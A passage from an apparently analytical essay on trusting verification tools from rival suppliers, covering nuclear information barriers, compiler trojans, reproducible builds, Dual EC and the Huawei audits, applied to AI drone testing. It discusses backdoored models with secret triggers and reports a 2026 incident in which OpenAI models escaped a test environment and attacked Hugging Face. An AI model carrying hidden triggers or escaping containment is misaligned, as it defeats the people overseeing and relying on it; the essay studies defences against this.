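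Luke took part on the American side and still considered the project proof that adversaries can design a device together. The specialists met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly conference calls, but he thought they should have talked more and that the work took much too long. Nine years passed between the provisional requirements and the demonstration, and many of the people involved were replaced in that time. He blamed budgets and policymakers for part of the delay. He also expected the host to supply the equipment even if both sides designed it, because the equipment has to meet the safety and security rules of the host's facilities.

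### The British-Norwegian project

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and its researchers wanted to know how a state without them could help check disarmament. The Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented Britain from showing them anything that might help someone build a bomb. The UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* explains that the team began with radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium so that everyone could discuss the technical problems freely.

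Norway and the United Kingdom each built a prototype from their joint design, and both prototypes worked in a June 2009 exercise on dismantling an imaginary bomb. The countries swapped roles for the exercise, so Norway played the nuclear-armed host. Their report, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), says that the host supplied all the equipment in the high-security area and that the inspectors did not authenticate it during the exercise. The design does make authentication easier, because before a measurement inspectors can ask the host to replace any module, then take the original away and examine it. After a measurement, they can examine every module except the one that processes the data, which is an obvious place for a hidden switch.

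A second exercise, at a British weapons site in December 2010, went less smoothly. The British hosts would not give the Norwegian inspectors plans of the building or explain how the warhead container was made. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors could not judge whether the host might fool the detector, and so could not work out a suitable way to use it. Even a detector that has not been tampered with is of limited use to inspectors who do not know what the host may have put around it.

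The team later adapted the device to plutonium and tested it in 2012 on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland. By 2015 it could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The two governments still had to work out how to interpret its results for an unknown item in a real weapons facility.

### Choosing a copy at random

In these projects, both sides wanted to be the last to examine the device in private. A host that examines the device last can add a hidden switch, and an inspecting party that does so can add a transmitter. In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues proposed a procedure that avoids this problem by using several copies of the device.

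The two states first develop the device together, and each keeps a reference copy built to the agreed design. Neither may include a "black box", a part that the other does not fully understand. The host then certifies several working copies. The inspecting party picks one at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home, where its engineers can dismantle them and check them against the design. Any remaining copies are stored under joint seal as spares. The two sides then test the chosen device together and use it.

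The host can let some copies of the device leave the country because they have never measured anything secret. It would be much more reluctant to release the copy that had measured a warhead.

Suppose the host makes ten copies and rigs three of them. The inspecting party chooses one for use and dismantles two others, and dismantling always reveals rigging. The host succeeds if the chosen copy is rigged and both dismantled copies are clean:

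(3/10) × (7/9) × (6/8) = 17.5 per cent.

The inspecting party finds the rigging if at least one of the two dismantled copies is rigged:

1 − (7/10) × (6/9) ≈ 53 per cent.

In the remaining 29 per cent of cases, the inspectors use a clean copy and never learn that others were rigged.

In this example, the host does best by rigging three copies. If it rigged five, its chance of success would fall to about 14 per cent, because the inspectors would be more likely to find a rigged copy. If it rigged only one, it would succeed 10 per cent of the time, and the inspectors would find the rigged copy 20 per cent of the time. Dismantling more copies would not reduce that 10 per cent, because when the host succeeds, the only rigged copy is the one in use. To reduce it, the inspecting party would have to insist on more copies to choose from. With a hundred, a single rigged copy would end up in use 1 per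 cent of the time.

The host's chance of success rises if the engineers can miss a rigged copy. If they recognise one only half the time, a host that rigs three succeeds about 24 per cent of the time. These figures also depend on nobody tampering with the chosen copy between selection and measurement, while it remains in the host's facility. The inspecting party would have to rely on seals and constant observation. MacArthur and colleagues warn that this could become cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody understood the practicalities well.

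Choosing copies at random does not protect against a weakness in the agreed design, because every copy would contain the weakness and still match the drawings. Only joint development can prevent this, and it depends on each side having engineers good enough to notice a weakness in what the other proposes.

### Old chips and divided work

Glaser and colleagues have tried to make the device easier to check by using electronics from the 1970s. Their prototype uses a 6502 processor, a chip found in early home computers. The chip has only a few thousand transistors, which leaves little room to hide anything. Nobody making it in the 1970s could have planned to sabotage a warhead detector that did not yet exist. The inspecting party would still have to make sure that the chip was not a modern imitation.

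The prototype compares an item with a template, a record of the gamma rays from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy bands and calculates

χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Nᵢ is the count in band i for the item and Tᵢ is the count in the template. The larger the result, the less the item resembles the template. With a threshold of 30, the device would wrongly reject about one genuine item in a thousand. A 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium passed all 100 of its measurements, though such a trial says nothing about how often a fake would pass.

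The template is as secret as the warhead, so the host could cheat by replacing it with a template made from a fake warhead. To prevent this, Glaser and colleagues store the template as holes in a punched card. The device reads the card and displays a hash, a long number calculated from the pattern of holes. Changing even one hole would change the hash, but the inspectors cannot work out the pattern from the hash. They record the hash when the card has matched a warhead they trust, perhaps one they chose themselves from a missile, and check that it is the same at every later inspection.

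Other researchers prefer modern equipment that many people have examined. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a prototype built on the Red Pitaya, a versatile single-board computer, and suggests using the same platform for different kinds of inspection. A widely used computer is easier to buy anonymously and to test, but it contains far more components that neither side designed.

One side could also supply the hardware and the other the firmware, the program built into it. If the host makes the hardware, it can be fairly sure that there is no hidden transmitter, and it can read the inspecting party's program before allowing it in. The inspecting party knows that its own program contains no hidden switch. But it would still have to examine the hardware, because the host could wire the green light so that the program doesn't control it.

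Two distrustful states can combine their work more safely in cryptography than by dividing a device's hardware and firmware between them. A divided device gives the right result only if both parts are trustworthy. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a system that uses American and Russian hash functions together and stays secure as long as at least one of them is sound. Each state records its warheads' movements in a form that the other cannot read but can check against treaty rules. The system doesn't measure anything, so it relies on each state entering accurate records.

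### Measuring without recording the secret

In 2014, researchers including Glaser proposed a measurement in which the detectors never hold the secret. They called it zero-knowledge, after a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing why it is true.

The inspectors send neutrons through the item and count how many reach detectors on the other side. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 3,700 counts to a particular detector. The host knows this and secretly loads that detector with about 6,300 counts beforehand, so it shows about 10,000 after the measurement. The host loads every other detector to reach the same total with a genuine warhead, so the inspectors learn nothing about the warhead's shape. A fake would let through a different pattern of neutrons, and some of the totals would differ noticeably from 10,000.

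Random variation does not reveal the secret either. Counts of this kind vary by roughly the square root of their average, so a total that averages 10,000 varies by about 100. If the counts the host loads into the detectors vary in the same way, the total varies by about 100 whether the warhead contributed 3,700 counts or 5,000.

The host could try to load a set of detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets, and the inspectors choose at random which to use on the item being inspected and which on a warhead they already trust. A host that had loaded one set to suit the fake would go undetected with probability 1/2. Repeating the procedure five times with new sets would reduce that probability to (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent.

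The detectors can be tubes of gel in which neutrons create visible bubbles, so inspectors can count the bubbles and have much less electronics to worry about. The inspectors still need a trusted warhead for comparison. If the host makes a mistake when loading the detectors, the uneven totals may reveal part of what it wanted to hide.

### Has anyone authenticated an information barrier?

Glaser and colleagues reported in 2020 that nobody had yet authenticated an information barrier. They said this was mostly because it is hard to get inspectors to trust the hardware, the software and the template.

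No later success is publicly known. Perry wrote in 2025 that the conflict between verification and secrecy had so far prevented agreements covering warheads more directly. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes an exercise on verifying warheads that still dealt with how negotiators balance confidence in the measures against concern about intrusion. Neither source surveys laboratory work, and governments may have made progress in secret.

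No pair of states is known to have completed both checks on a device used on a real weapon, even though experienced physicists have worked for decades on a question as narrow as whether a container holds two kilograms of plutonium. This does not show that authentication is impossible, since no treaty has required such a device and the projects mostly ended or slowed down when governments lost interest. AVNG and the British-Norwegian prototypes gave their observers partial confidence, which a less demanding inspecting party might have accepted.

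### What AI assurance could borrow

The recipient of an assurance tool is in a better position than either side in a warhead inspection. It owns the drone and also relies on the result, so it carries out both certification and authentication. It can examine the tool last and keep it afterwards. The two states would face the full problem of a warhead inspection only if the supplier also wanted to see the result, for example to check a promise to keep humans involved in military operations. The recipient might then want to fake a pass, and the supplier might want to learn more than the pass revealed.

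The recipient could copy AVNG's separation of control and measurement when it tries the testing program on planted faults. If its engineers mix the faulty versions with the ones they want to assess, and label them all alike, the program cannot easily detect which runs are checks. A trojan with a secret trigger could still pass these checks, just as AVNG's design could not rule out a signal in the radiation.

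Random selection would help more with the computers that run the program than with the program itself, because engineers can check in seconds whether ten copies of a program are identical by comparing their hashes. The recipient could buy twenty computers from ordinary shops, use one and dismantle several. It could also draw the test missions at random from a pool of the supplier's missions and its own. If the supplier had put a trigger in only a few of its missions, the draw might miss them. If it had put the trigger in all of them, a faulty drone would pass the supplier's missions and fail similar ones the recipient had written.

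Joint design could also work for AI, at least for the rules that a drone must obey and the format of the test results. Keeping the tool simple would be much harder. *Design Guidelines for Authentication* (2001) recommends a minimal operating system or none at all, and software with no unnecessary functions. It also calls for the source code, the build instructions and copies of the compilers, so that the inspecting party has what it needs to rebuild the program. A trained model with 7 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, roughly 10,000 times the capacity of a floppy disk. If the model is a general language model, most of its functions are unrelated to judging drones.

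Plutonium's behavior also doesn't change over time, so a good detector doesn't need updating. Drone software may change every month, so both states would have to keep checking updates to the testing program. AVNG took nine years to reach its only demonstration. Governments may be unwilling to pay for these repeated checks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that states would probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a lower priority, though this could change as the risks became more pressing.

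Two states could still use the nuclear methods for a small, stable part of the tool. A program that only checks whether a drone stayed inside an agreed area might need a few hundred lines of code and no updates for years. Engineers from both states could write it together and run it on a very simple computer, and each side could take copies home to examine.

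## Do open specifications and home-built tools remove the danger?

A recipient that distrusts its supplier can take less from it and do more of the work at home. In the 1960s the Americans gave Soviet engineers only the idea of a coded lock, and in the 1990s Russians designed the TOBOS warhead monitors themselves, with American money and advice. The furthest step is self-implementation, in which the recipient builds its own version from a published idea or specification and accepts no finished product.

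### From an idea to a trained model

The supplier of the drone-testing program could share its knowledge in at least five forms.

| What the supplier shares | What the recipient must do itself | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A general idea | Design, write and test everything | That the idea suits its own forces |
| A written specification | Write and test the code | The rules and numbers in the document, and its choice of what to leave out |
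| Source code | Read the code, compile it and check the libraries | The compiler, the hardware and its own readers' ability to spot a flaw |
| A finished program | Isolate the program and test it from outside | That the program does nothing beyond what the supplier describes |
| A trained model | Isolate the model and test it from outside | Weights that nobody can read, and the data that shaped them |

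The safest forms of help are also the least useful. The advice "Test your drones in simulation before you deploy them" contains no backdoor, but the recipient's engineers surely knew it already. They lack the supplier's experience of which tests matter and how to run them, and most of that experience is in the specification, the code and the models.

The order is only a rough guide to the danger. A backdoor may be easier to hide in a 500-page specification than in a finished program of 200 instructions, which an engineer can examine one by one.

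### Why reading the source code is not enough

Supplying source code is a compromise that gives the recipient the benefit of years of work and lets it read all of the code. But reading the code doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a computer runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a compiler could put a trojan into a program whose source code was clean.

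Thompson's example began with a change to the compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler translated Unix's login program, it would add a second password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he needed a way to hide it. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use the existing version to produce the next one. Thompson added another change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a new copy of itself. After compiling this once, he could delete both changes from the source. The working compiler would still contain them and pass them on to every later version.

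A state that supplied both the drone-testing program and its compiler could hide a backdoor that appears in neither one's source code. The recipient's engineers might read every line of that code, find nothing, and still end up with a program that passes faulty drones.

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick would work in other software that handles programs, and even in microcode, the lowest level of instructions inside a processor. Taken literally, his rule would exclude almost every computer the recipient already uses, so engineers have looked for ways to check programs that other people helped to make.

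### Getting the identical program from the same source

Someone can also tamper with a program while its maker is compiling it, without touching the source code or planting anything permanent in the compiler. In December 2020 the public learned that attackers had done this to Orion, a product of the American company SolarWinds, and had used the altered program to break into several US government agencies.

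A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a program that is identical down to the last bit. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) explains how independent parties can use this property to check a finished program. The supplier of the drone-testing program would publish its source code and list the exact version of the compiler and of every library. The recipient would compile the program on its own computers, and perhaps a Swiss university and a Brazilian company would do the same. Each would calculate a hash of the result. If all the hashes match the hash of the supplier's finished program, that program almost certainly came from the published source and the listed tools.

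Hashes can differ for innocent reasons. Many programs record when they were compiled or in which folder, and some compilers process files in an arbitrary order. The developers of Debian, a free operating system, look for such differences by compiling each software package twice under different conditions, with the second computer's clock set 18 months ahead. By 2021, more than 95 per cent of Debian's 30,000 or so packages gave identical results.

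Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that when builders report different hashes, the one reported by more than half of them may be right. A recipient of a rival's software should be stricter, because the supplier might secretly control several of the builders. If any hash differs, the recipient should refuse to run the program until its own engineers can explain why.

Finding enough builders may be difficult. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) reports that very few independent verifiers exist, even though much important software is already reproducible. F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android programs, runs a server that recompiles its apps after publication and compares the results. But *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) notes that F-Droid can exempt packages that need a lot of computing power. A large drone simulator might well be one of those.

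A recipient that compiles the program itself does not need the supplier's copy. Comparing hashes is still worthwhile, because it could reveal that someone had tampered with the recipient's own computers. But it does not protect against Thompson's attack. The builders have agreed to use the same compiler, so if that compiler contains a trojan, they will all produce the same corrupted program and their hashes will match.

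### Comparing the results of different compilers

The American computer scientist David Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect a compiler like Thompson's using an unrelated one. Here compile(s, C) means the program that compiler C produces from source code s. Suppose the recipient suspects compiler A and has both A's source code s and another compiler T that can translate s.

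The engineers begin by using A to compile its own source code, which should give an exact copy of A:

compile(s, A) = A.

This confirms that they have the right version of the source and the right settings. It does not rule out a trojan, because a compiler like Thompson's would put it back.

Next they use T to compile the same source code. The result is a new compiler,

B = compile(s, T).

Its machine instructions will differ from A's, because T translates in its own way, but it should do the same job as A. Finally, they use B to compile s once more and check whether

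compile(s, B) = A.

If A has no trojan, A and B implement the same source code and must translate s in the same way, so the two files match bit for bit. If A contains a trojan that is missing from s, B will not have it, and the files will differ.

Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions. He also tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small, deliberately corrupted one. Compiler T can have faults or even its own trojan, as long as they do not affect this comparison. To escape detection, a supplier would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way. The recipient can make that harder by choosing a T from another country, or one so old that its makers could not have known about A. An old compiler may be too slow for everyday work, but the recipient needs it only for the test.

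A mismatch does not prove sabotage, since Wheeler found that many organisations keep records too poor to recreate their own programs exactly. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read that code. After both checks, the recipient can be fairly confident that it is running the program its engineers read. But the engineers may have missed a flaw, or the program may faithfully follow a bad specification.

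### Dual EC

Dual EC, the American random-number standard with a suspected backdoor, stretched a small amount of real randomness into a long series of numbers. Programs used these numbers to make secret keys, so the numbers needed to be unpredictable to anyone else.

The method uses points on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which it is possible to multiply a point by a whole number. The multiplication is easy, but working out the multiplier from the result is infeasible on curves of the size used. The standard fixed two points, P and Q. At each step the generator starts from a secret number s and calculates

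r = x(sP), output = x(rQ), next s = x(rP),

where x( ) is the horizontal coordinate of a point. It removes 16 bits from the output before releasing it.

Now suppose that someone knows a number e for which eQ = P. That person can take an output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recover the point rQ. Then

e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP,

which gives the generator's next secret number and so everything it will produce afterwards. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, 32 bytes of output are enough for the attack. A number e always exists, but nobody can feasibly calculate it from P and Q alone. Whoever made Q by multiplying P by a secret number would know it. An expert who reads the standard can therefore see that a backdoor is possible, but cannot tell whether anyone has the key.

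Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) trace in *Dual EC* how the method became a standard. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was well advanced on a standard for generating random numbers that did not include Dual EC. The American delegation objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC with its two points. ISO included the method in its 2005 standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in June 2006, although researchers in Norway and the Netherlands had shown that the numbers Dual EC produced were not properly random. NIST did not name a designer in its documents, but one of its cryptographers later said that the NSA had provided the method.

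That cryptographer, John Kelsey, had asked about Q in October 2004. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied by email that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that Q could have come from an open procedure, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Their emails became public only in 2014.

In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, described the attack in a conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They pointed out that the standard did not specify how Q had been derived. That November, Schneier on Security's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* said the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST kept Dual EC and wrote to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would.

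On 5 September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the preferred or default method in one of RSA's products. The proof is incomplete because nobody is known to have published the number e, but the memos, the emails and the payment are strong evidence that the NSA created the weakness deliberately.

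NIST reacted quickly this time. In a bulletin that September, NIST (2013) admitted that the standard had not described the origin of the points, strongly recommended that people stop using Dual EC, and reopened the document for comment. The following April, NIST (2014) removed the method from its draft, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. It also began reviewing how it develops cryptographic standards. The final revision, announced in June 2015, kept the other three methods.

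A state that distrusted all American software could have downloaded the specification, written its own program, compiled it with its own compiler and run it on its own chips. If it had used the point Q printed in the standard, its program would still have contained the backdoor. It could have avoided this by generating its own points, which the standard allowed, but its engineers would first have had to understand why the choice mattered.

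### Explaining every number

A designer can remove much of this suspicion by publishing the origin of every constant. If Dual EC's designers had calculated Q from a public phrase by a fixed procedure, anyone could have repeated the calculation. The designers would also have been very unlikely to know e, because they would not have produced Q by multiplying P by a secret number.

The protection is weaker if the supplier can choose the phrase and the procedure freely. Suppose that one constant in a million has a weakness that only the supplier knows how to exploit. If the supplier makes 20 small decisions, each between two reasonable options, it can try 2^20, or about 1.05 million, constants. It has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one weak constant, and can publish an innocent-looking explanation for it. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014)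 deals with this kind of sabotage.

Two states could choose a constant together so that neither can rig it. Each picks a random number and publishes only the number's hash. Once both hashes are public, each state reveals its number, and a formula agreed beforehand turns the two numbers into the constant. Neither state can change its number after seeing the other's, because the new number would not match the hash it published.

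A specification for testing drones would contain many numbers of a more ordinary kind. It might require stable flight in gusts of up to 14 metres per second. If the supplier knew that the recipient's drones lose control at 15, that limit would suit it, because the test would miss the weakness. The supplier should explain the figure, for instance with weather records from the region where the drones will fly. The recipient can also raise the limit, which is easy if it wrote the program itself.

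### Which work could rivals share?

For AI safety work, Bucknall and colleagues prefer cooperation on verification mechanisms and shared protocols to cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations, although they do not advise against the latter. For each area, they ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

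They favour verification because the parties can often limit it to facts that both already know. Their model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states may fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed type and resolution. The observed state may inspect the aircraft before takeoff or supply its own. They also favour protocols because these mostly consist of common knowledge, and nobody needs access to a rival's AI systems to write them.

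For that reason, Bucknall and colleagues also think work on protocols gives rivals no direct way to cause harm. Dual EC suggests this is too optimistic, because the NSA did not need access to anyone's computers as long as other people followed the standard. They recognise that states steer international standards to their advantage, but consider serious misuse the exception. A protocol for reporting AI accidents probably carries little risk, but one that prescribes a calculation or a pass mark needs much closer examination.

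They are more worried about verification. A state could plant a "verification backdoor" in a jointly developed mechanism and use it to feign compliance, as it could with a hidden switch in a warhead detector. They suggest developing the whole mechanism in the open and paying large bounties to outsiders who find flaws.

### Would a military trust public review?

Dual EC gives some grounds for trusting public review. Academics and company researchers found both the poor randomness and the possible backdoor without help from the NSA. By the end of 2007, according to Bernstein and colleagues, public cryptographers considered the method dead. A military that followed their work could have avoided it almost six years before the leaks.

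But dozens of commercial products still offered Dual EC in 2013 because their makers relied on the standards body. Two employees of the company Certicom had discovered the attack by January 2005 but apparently did not report it to the American committee drafting the standard.

Bounties could encourage such people to speak, though an intelligence service can offer more money for silence. If each person who finds a flaw has only a 30 per cent chance of reporting it, and five people find it independently, the chance that at least one reports it is

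1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83 per cent.

With a single finder it would be only 30 per cent. Public review is therefore more reliable for software that many capable people want to examine. A short cryptographic method attracts experts from around the world, but a drone simulator with a million lines of code might attract very few, and some of those could work for the supplier.

Public test frameworks for AI already exist, including Britain's Inspect and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Bucknall and colleagues report that an international network of AI safety institutes used both in a pilot testing exercise. A military can download such a framework without revealing its interest to the supplier, have its own engineers read the code, and add secret tests. A cautious military would probably treat the findings of public reviewers as a useful addition to its own inspection, but it would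 have no outside help with the secret tests.

### A Chinese model inside an American company

Trained models have also been shared in this way. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later said that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from a test environment. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading models hosted by other companies, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. Using AI agents, it analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days.

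In its disclosure, the company credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis. Press accounts gave the Chinese model a larger role. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the model helped detect the attack, and Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* quotes the company's head of machine learning as saying that the model helped contain it.

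Hugging Face pointed out that neither the attacker's data nor the passwords and keys it referred to had left the company's systems. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, Z.ai could not see its questions or switch the model off. A recipient that runs a model itself gets the same benefits as long as it also blocks outgoing connections, since an AI agent with internet access could send data out on its own.

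Running the model at home does not change the weights, so a trojan in them would still work. Suppose that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 to overlook any command containing a certain string of characters, and that a Chinese intelligence service later broke into an American network. The intruders could include the string in their commands, and the victim's engineers would then copy it into the model when they asked it to analyse the attack. There is no sign that GLM-5.2 contains such a trojan, but the disclosure mentions no search for one. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, the head of a company that promotes "trust scores" for AI advised users to test open models for changes in behaviour as well as flaws in their code. The advice is sound, although he has a commercial interest in giving it and such tests can miss a well-hidden trigger.

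Reproducible builds do little for models. A hash can show that everybody has the same weights, but those weights may contain a trojan. To check that the weights came from the stated data, the recipient would have to train the model again, which is expensive for a large one. The new weights would also rarely be identical, because thousands of processors working in parallel add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. Even an exact match would not rule out a trojan that came from the training data.

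Hugging Face took less risk than a military would, because its engineers used the model for one investigation and could check important findings against the records. Nobody has time to check the decisions of an onboard monitor that determines in a fraction of a second whether a drone may fire.

### What it costs to build the tool at home

A recipient that writes its own testing program loses much of the supplier's know-how. A specification can require the program to simulate glare from wet roads, but it seldom includes the supplier's earlier simulations that made the glare too weak. The recipient's engineers may have to repeat those mistakes, and meanwhile the drones fly without good tests. If the work takes three years, the recipient avoids the risk of a foreign backdoor but has three more years of avoidable accidents.

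People who build their own tools will also make mistakes. Bernstein and colleagues write that when software developers quietly design their own random-number generators, public scrutiny usually shows that the generators are unsafe. A good specification does not prevent mistakes in the programs that implement it. Project Bullrun reports bugs in programs that implemented Dual EC, and the versions from RSA, Microsoft and OpenSSL differed in how easy they were to exploit.

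A recipient could limit both dangers by using its own program together with the supplier's, and clearing a drone only if it passes both. Suppose, as before, that one new version of the drone software in ten has a dangerous fault. The home-built program misses 10 per cent of the faulty versions, the supplier's program misses 5 per cent, and neither fails a sound one. If their mistakes are independent, the probability of a dangerous fault after two passes is

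(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.06 per cent.

If a trojan makes the supplier's program pass everything, the probability rises to about 1.1 per cent, the same as with the home-built program alone. The supplier could still make its program fail sound drones, but the recipient could override a failure that its own engineers could not reproduce. The benefit shrinks if both programs follow the same specification, because they will tend to miss the same faults. Using both programs also does not stop the supplier's program from spying, so the recipient would still have to isolate it.

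A recipient that writes its own program also gives other states no proof that it has done the work well. The supplier offered its program because it feared accidents with the recipient's drones, and the recipient's claim to have written something just as good will not reassure it much. Outsiders have had the same difficulty with Pakistan's home-built weapon codes. The supplier could publish sample cases and ask how the recipient's program scored on them, but it would have to trust the answer. The recipient could give better evidence only by letting someone else examine its program.

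## Can an audit clear a product from a distrusted supplier?

For about ten years, British inspectors with the same security clearance as intelligence officers examined products made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. They reported several hundred flaws in 2018 alone. British officials blamed poor engineering rather than the Chinese state, but in 2020 the government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks. The inspections were probably the most thorough examination of a distrusted supplier that any government has described in public, although they covered mobile network equipment rather than weapons.

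### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre, employed its inspectors and paid for their work. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee was uneasy about a supplier inspecting its own products. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *HCSEC Report*, the National Security Adviser responded to the committee's review by recommending a board to oversee the centre.

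The board first met in 2014. Its chair was the head of what is now the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive. The members tried to agree, but GCHQ could decide if they did not. GCHQ also led the appointment of the centre's managers, and the NCSC approved the list of products to examine. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering.

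The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. British security officials had approved its new building, and Huawei's headquarters had approved it as a safe place to keep all of the company's source code. Huawei was supposed to deliver code within 30 days of a request from the inspectors, and hardware within 12 weeks. In 2020 it was late on six of nine hardware requests, though the board thought this had done no harm.

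### What the inspectors found

In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report*, the board was satisfied that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". From 2018 it gave only "limited assurance" of this. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* explains why in unusual detail, and Huawei's representatives on the board agreed to its publication.

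The inspectors compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The earlier one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and 304 partial copies. An engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy would have had to find all the others. The later version had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

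Some of the code was misleading. Huawei told its programmers to copy data with functions that check whether the data will fit in the memory set aside for it. In places they used a function with "safe" in its name, but a line elsewhere redefined that name to run an unsafe function instead. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice rather than correcting it. A saboteur could have written the same line to leave a way into the base station.

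The inspectors also needed to know whether the code they read was the code running in British networks. This was very difficult to establish because the computers Huawei used to compile its products contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different programs from the same source code. After eight years of inspections, the board still could not be confident that the inspected code matched the code in use. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the centre had confirmed a match for eight product builds by the end of 2019, but had needed a special project to do so. Britain's four mobile operators were also using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the inspectors had to examine each separately.

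Some flaws remained in use long after they were found. In 2018, the oversight board complained about an outdated operating system in a very large number of Huawei's circuit boards. At the start of 2021, a quarter of those circuit boards were still in use and awaiting repair or replacement. Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020, but the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records no overall improvement in quality that year.

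The inspections found many weaknesses in Huawei's products that a range of attackers could exploit, but they did not establish that Huawei was spying. The NCSC said in 2019 that it did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. That judgment covers only the flaws its inspectors had found, so it does not rule out a backdoor they had missed.

### Why Britain ordered the removal

In January 2020, the government decided that operators could keep using Huawei equipment within limits, although the board had been giving only limited assurance for more than a year. On 15 May, the United States extended its sanctions to chips that Huawei designed itself, if their manufacturers used American technology. The British government reversed its decision in July.

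The NCSC expected Huawei to redesign its equipment around unfamiliar chips, or to try to replace American design tools with untested ones. It thought gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. The sanctions also barred Huawei from sending the centre some of the products and designs it was supposed to examine, because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. Huawei moved the centre into a separate firm that November to get round this restriction.

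On 14 July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they already had from their 5G networks by 2027. The UK government's *Factsheet 5* attributes the purchasing ban to the NCSC's loss of confidence in future equipment. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, a commentary from a London defence institute, attributes the change more to the effect of sanctions on supply than to a new view of the technical risks. It also notes that China's standing in Britain had suffered badly. Washington and many Conservative members of parliament had been pressing for a ban, so ministers might have changed course even without the sanctions.

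Britain's treatment of fibre broadband suggests that the audit was never the only consideration. The NCSC could not promise to make Huawei's redesigned fibre equipment safe, but was willing to allow it for a short period because a ban would have left Britain with one established supplier. It also opposed removing Huawei equipment from every network because it thought removal would create greater risks than keeping it. The inspectors distrusted Huawei in both markets, but Britain had better alternatives for 5G. The government has since closed the oversight committee and says that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

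### Kaspersky's transparency centres

Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, opened its code to inspection in the hope of avoiding bans. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove its products. The department cited the company's alleged ties to Russian intelligence and said Russian law could compel it to help. A month later Kaspersky announced a transparency programme, and in 2018 it opened a centre in Zurich where governments and business customers could read its source code, updates and malware-detection rules. Visitors could also have the code compiled and compared with the released product. More centres followed in other countries, and an accounting firm checked how Kaspersky protected its updates against unauthorised changes.

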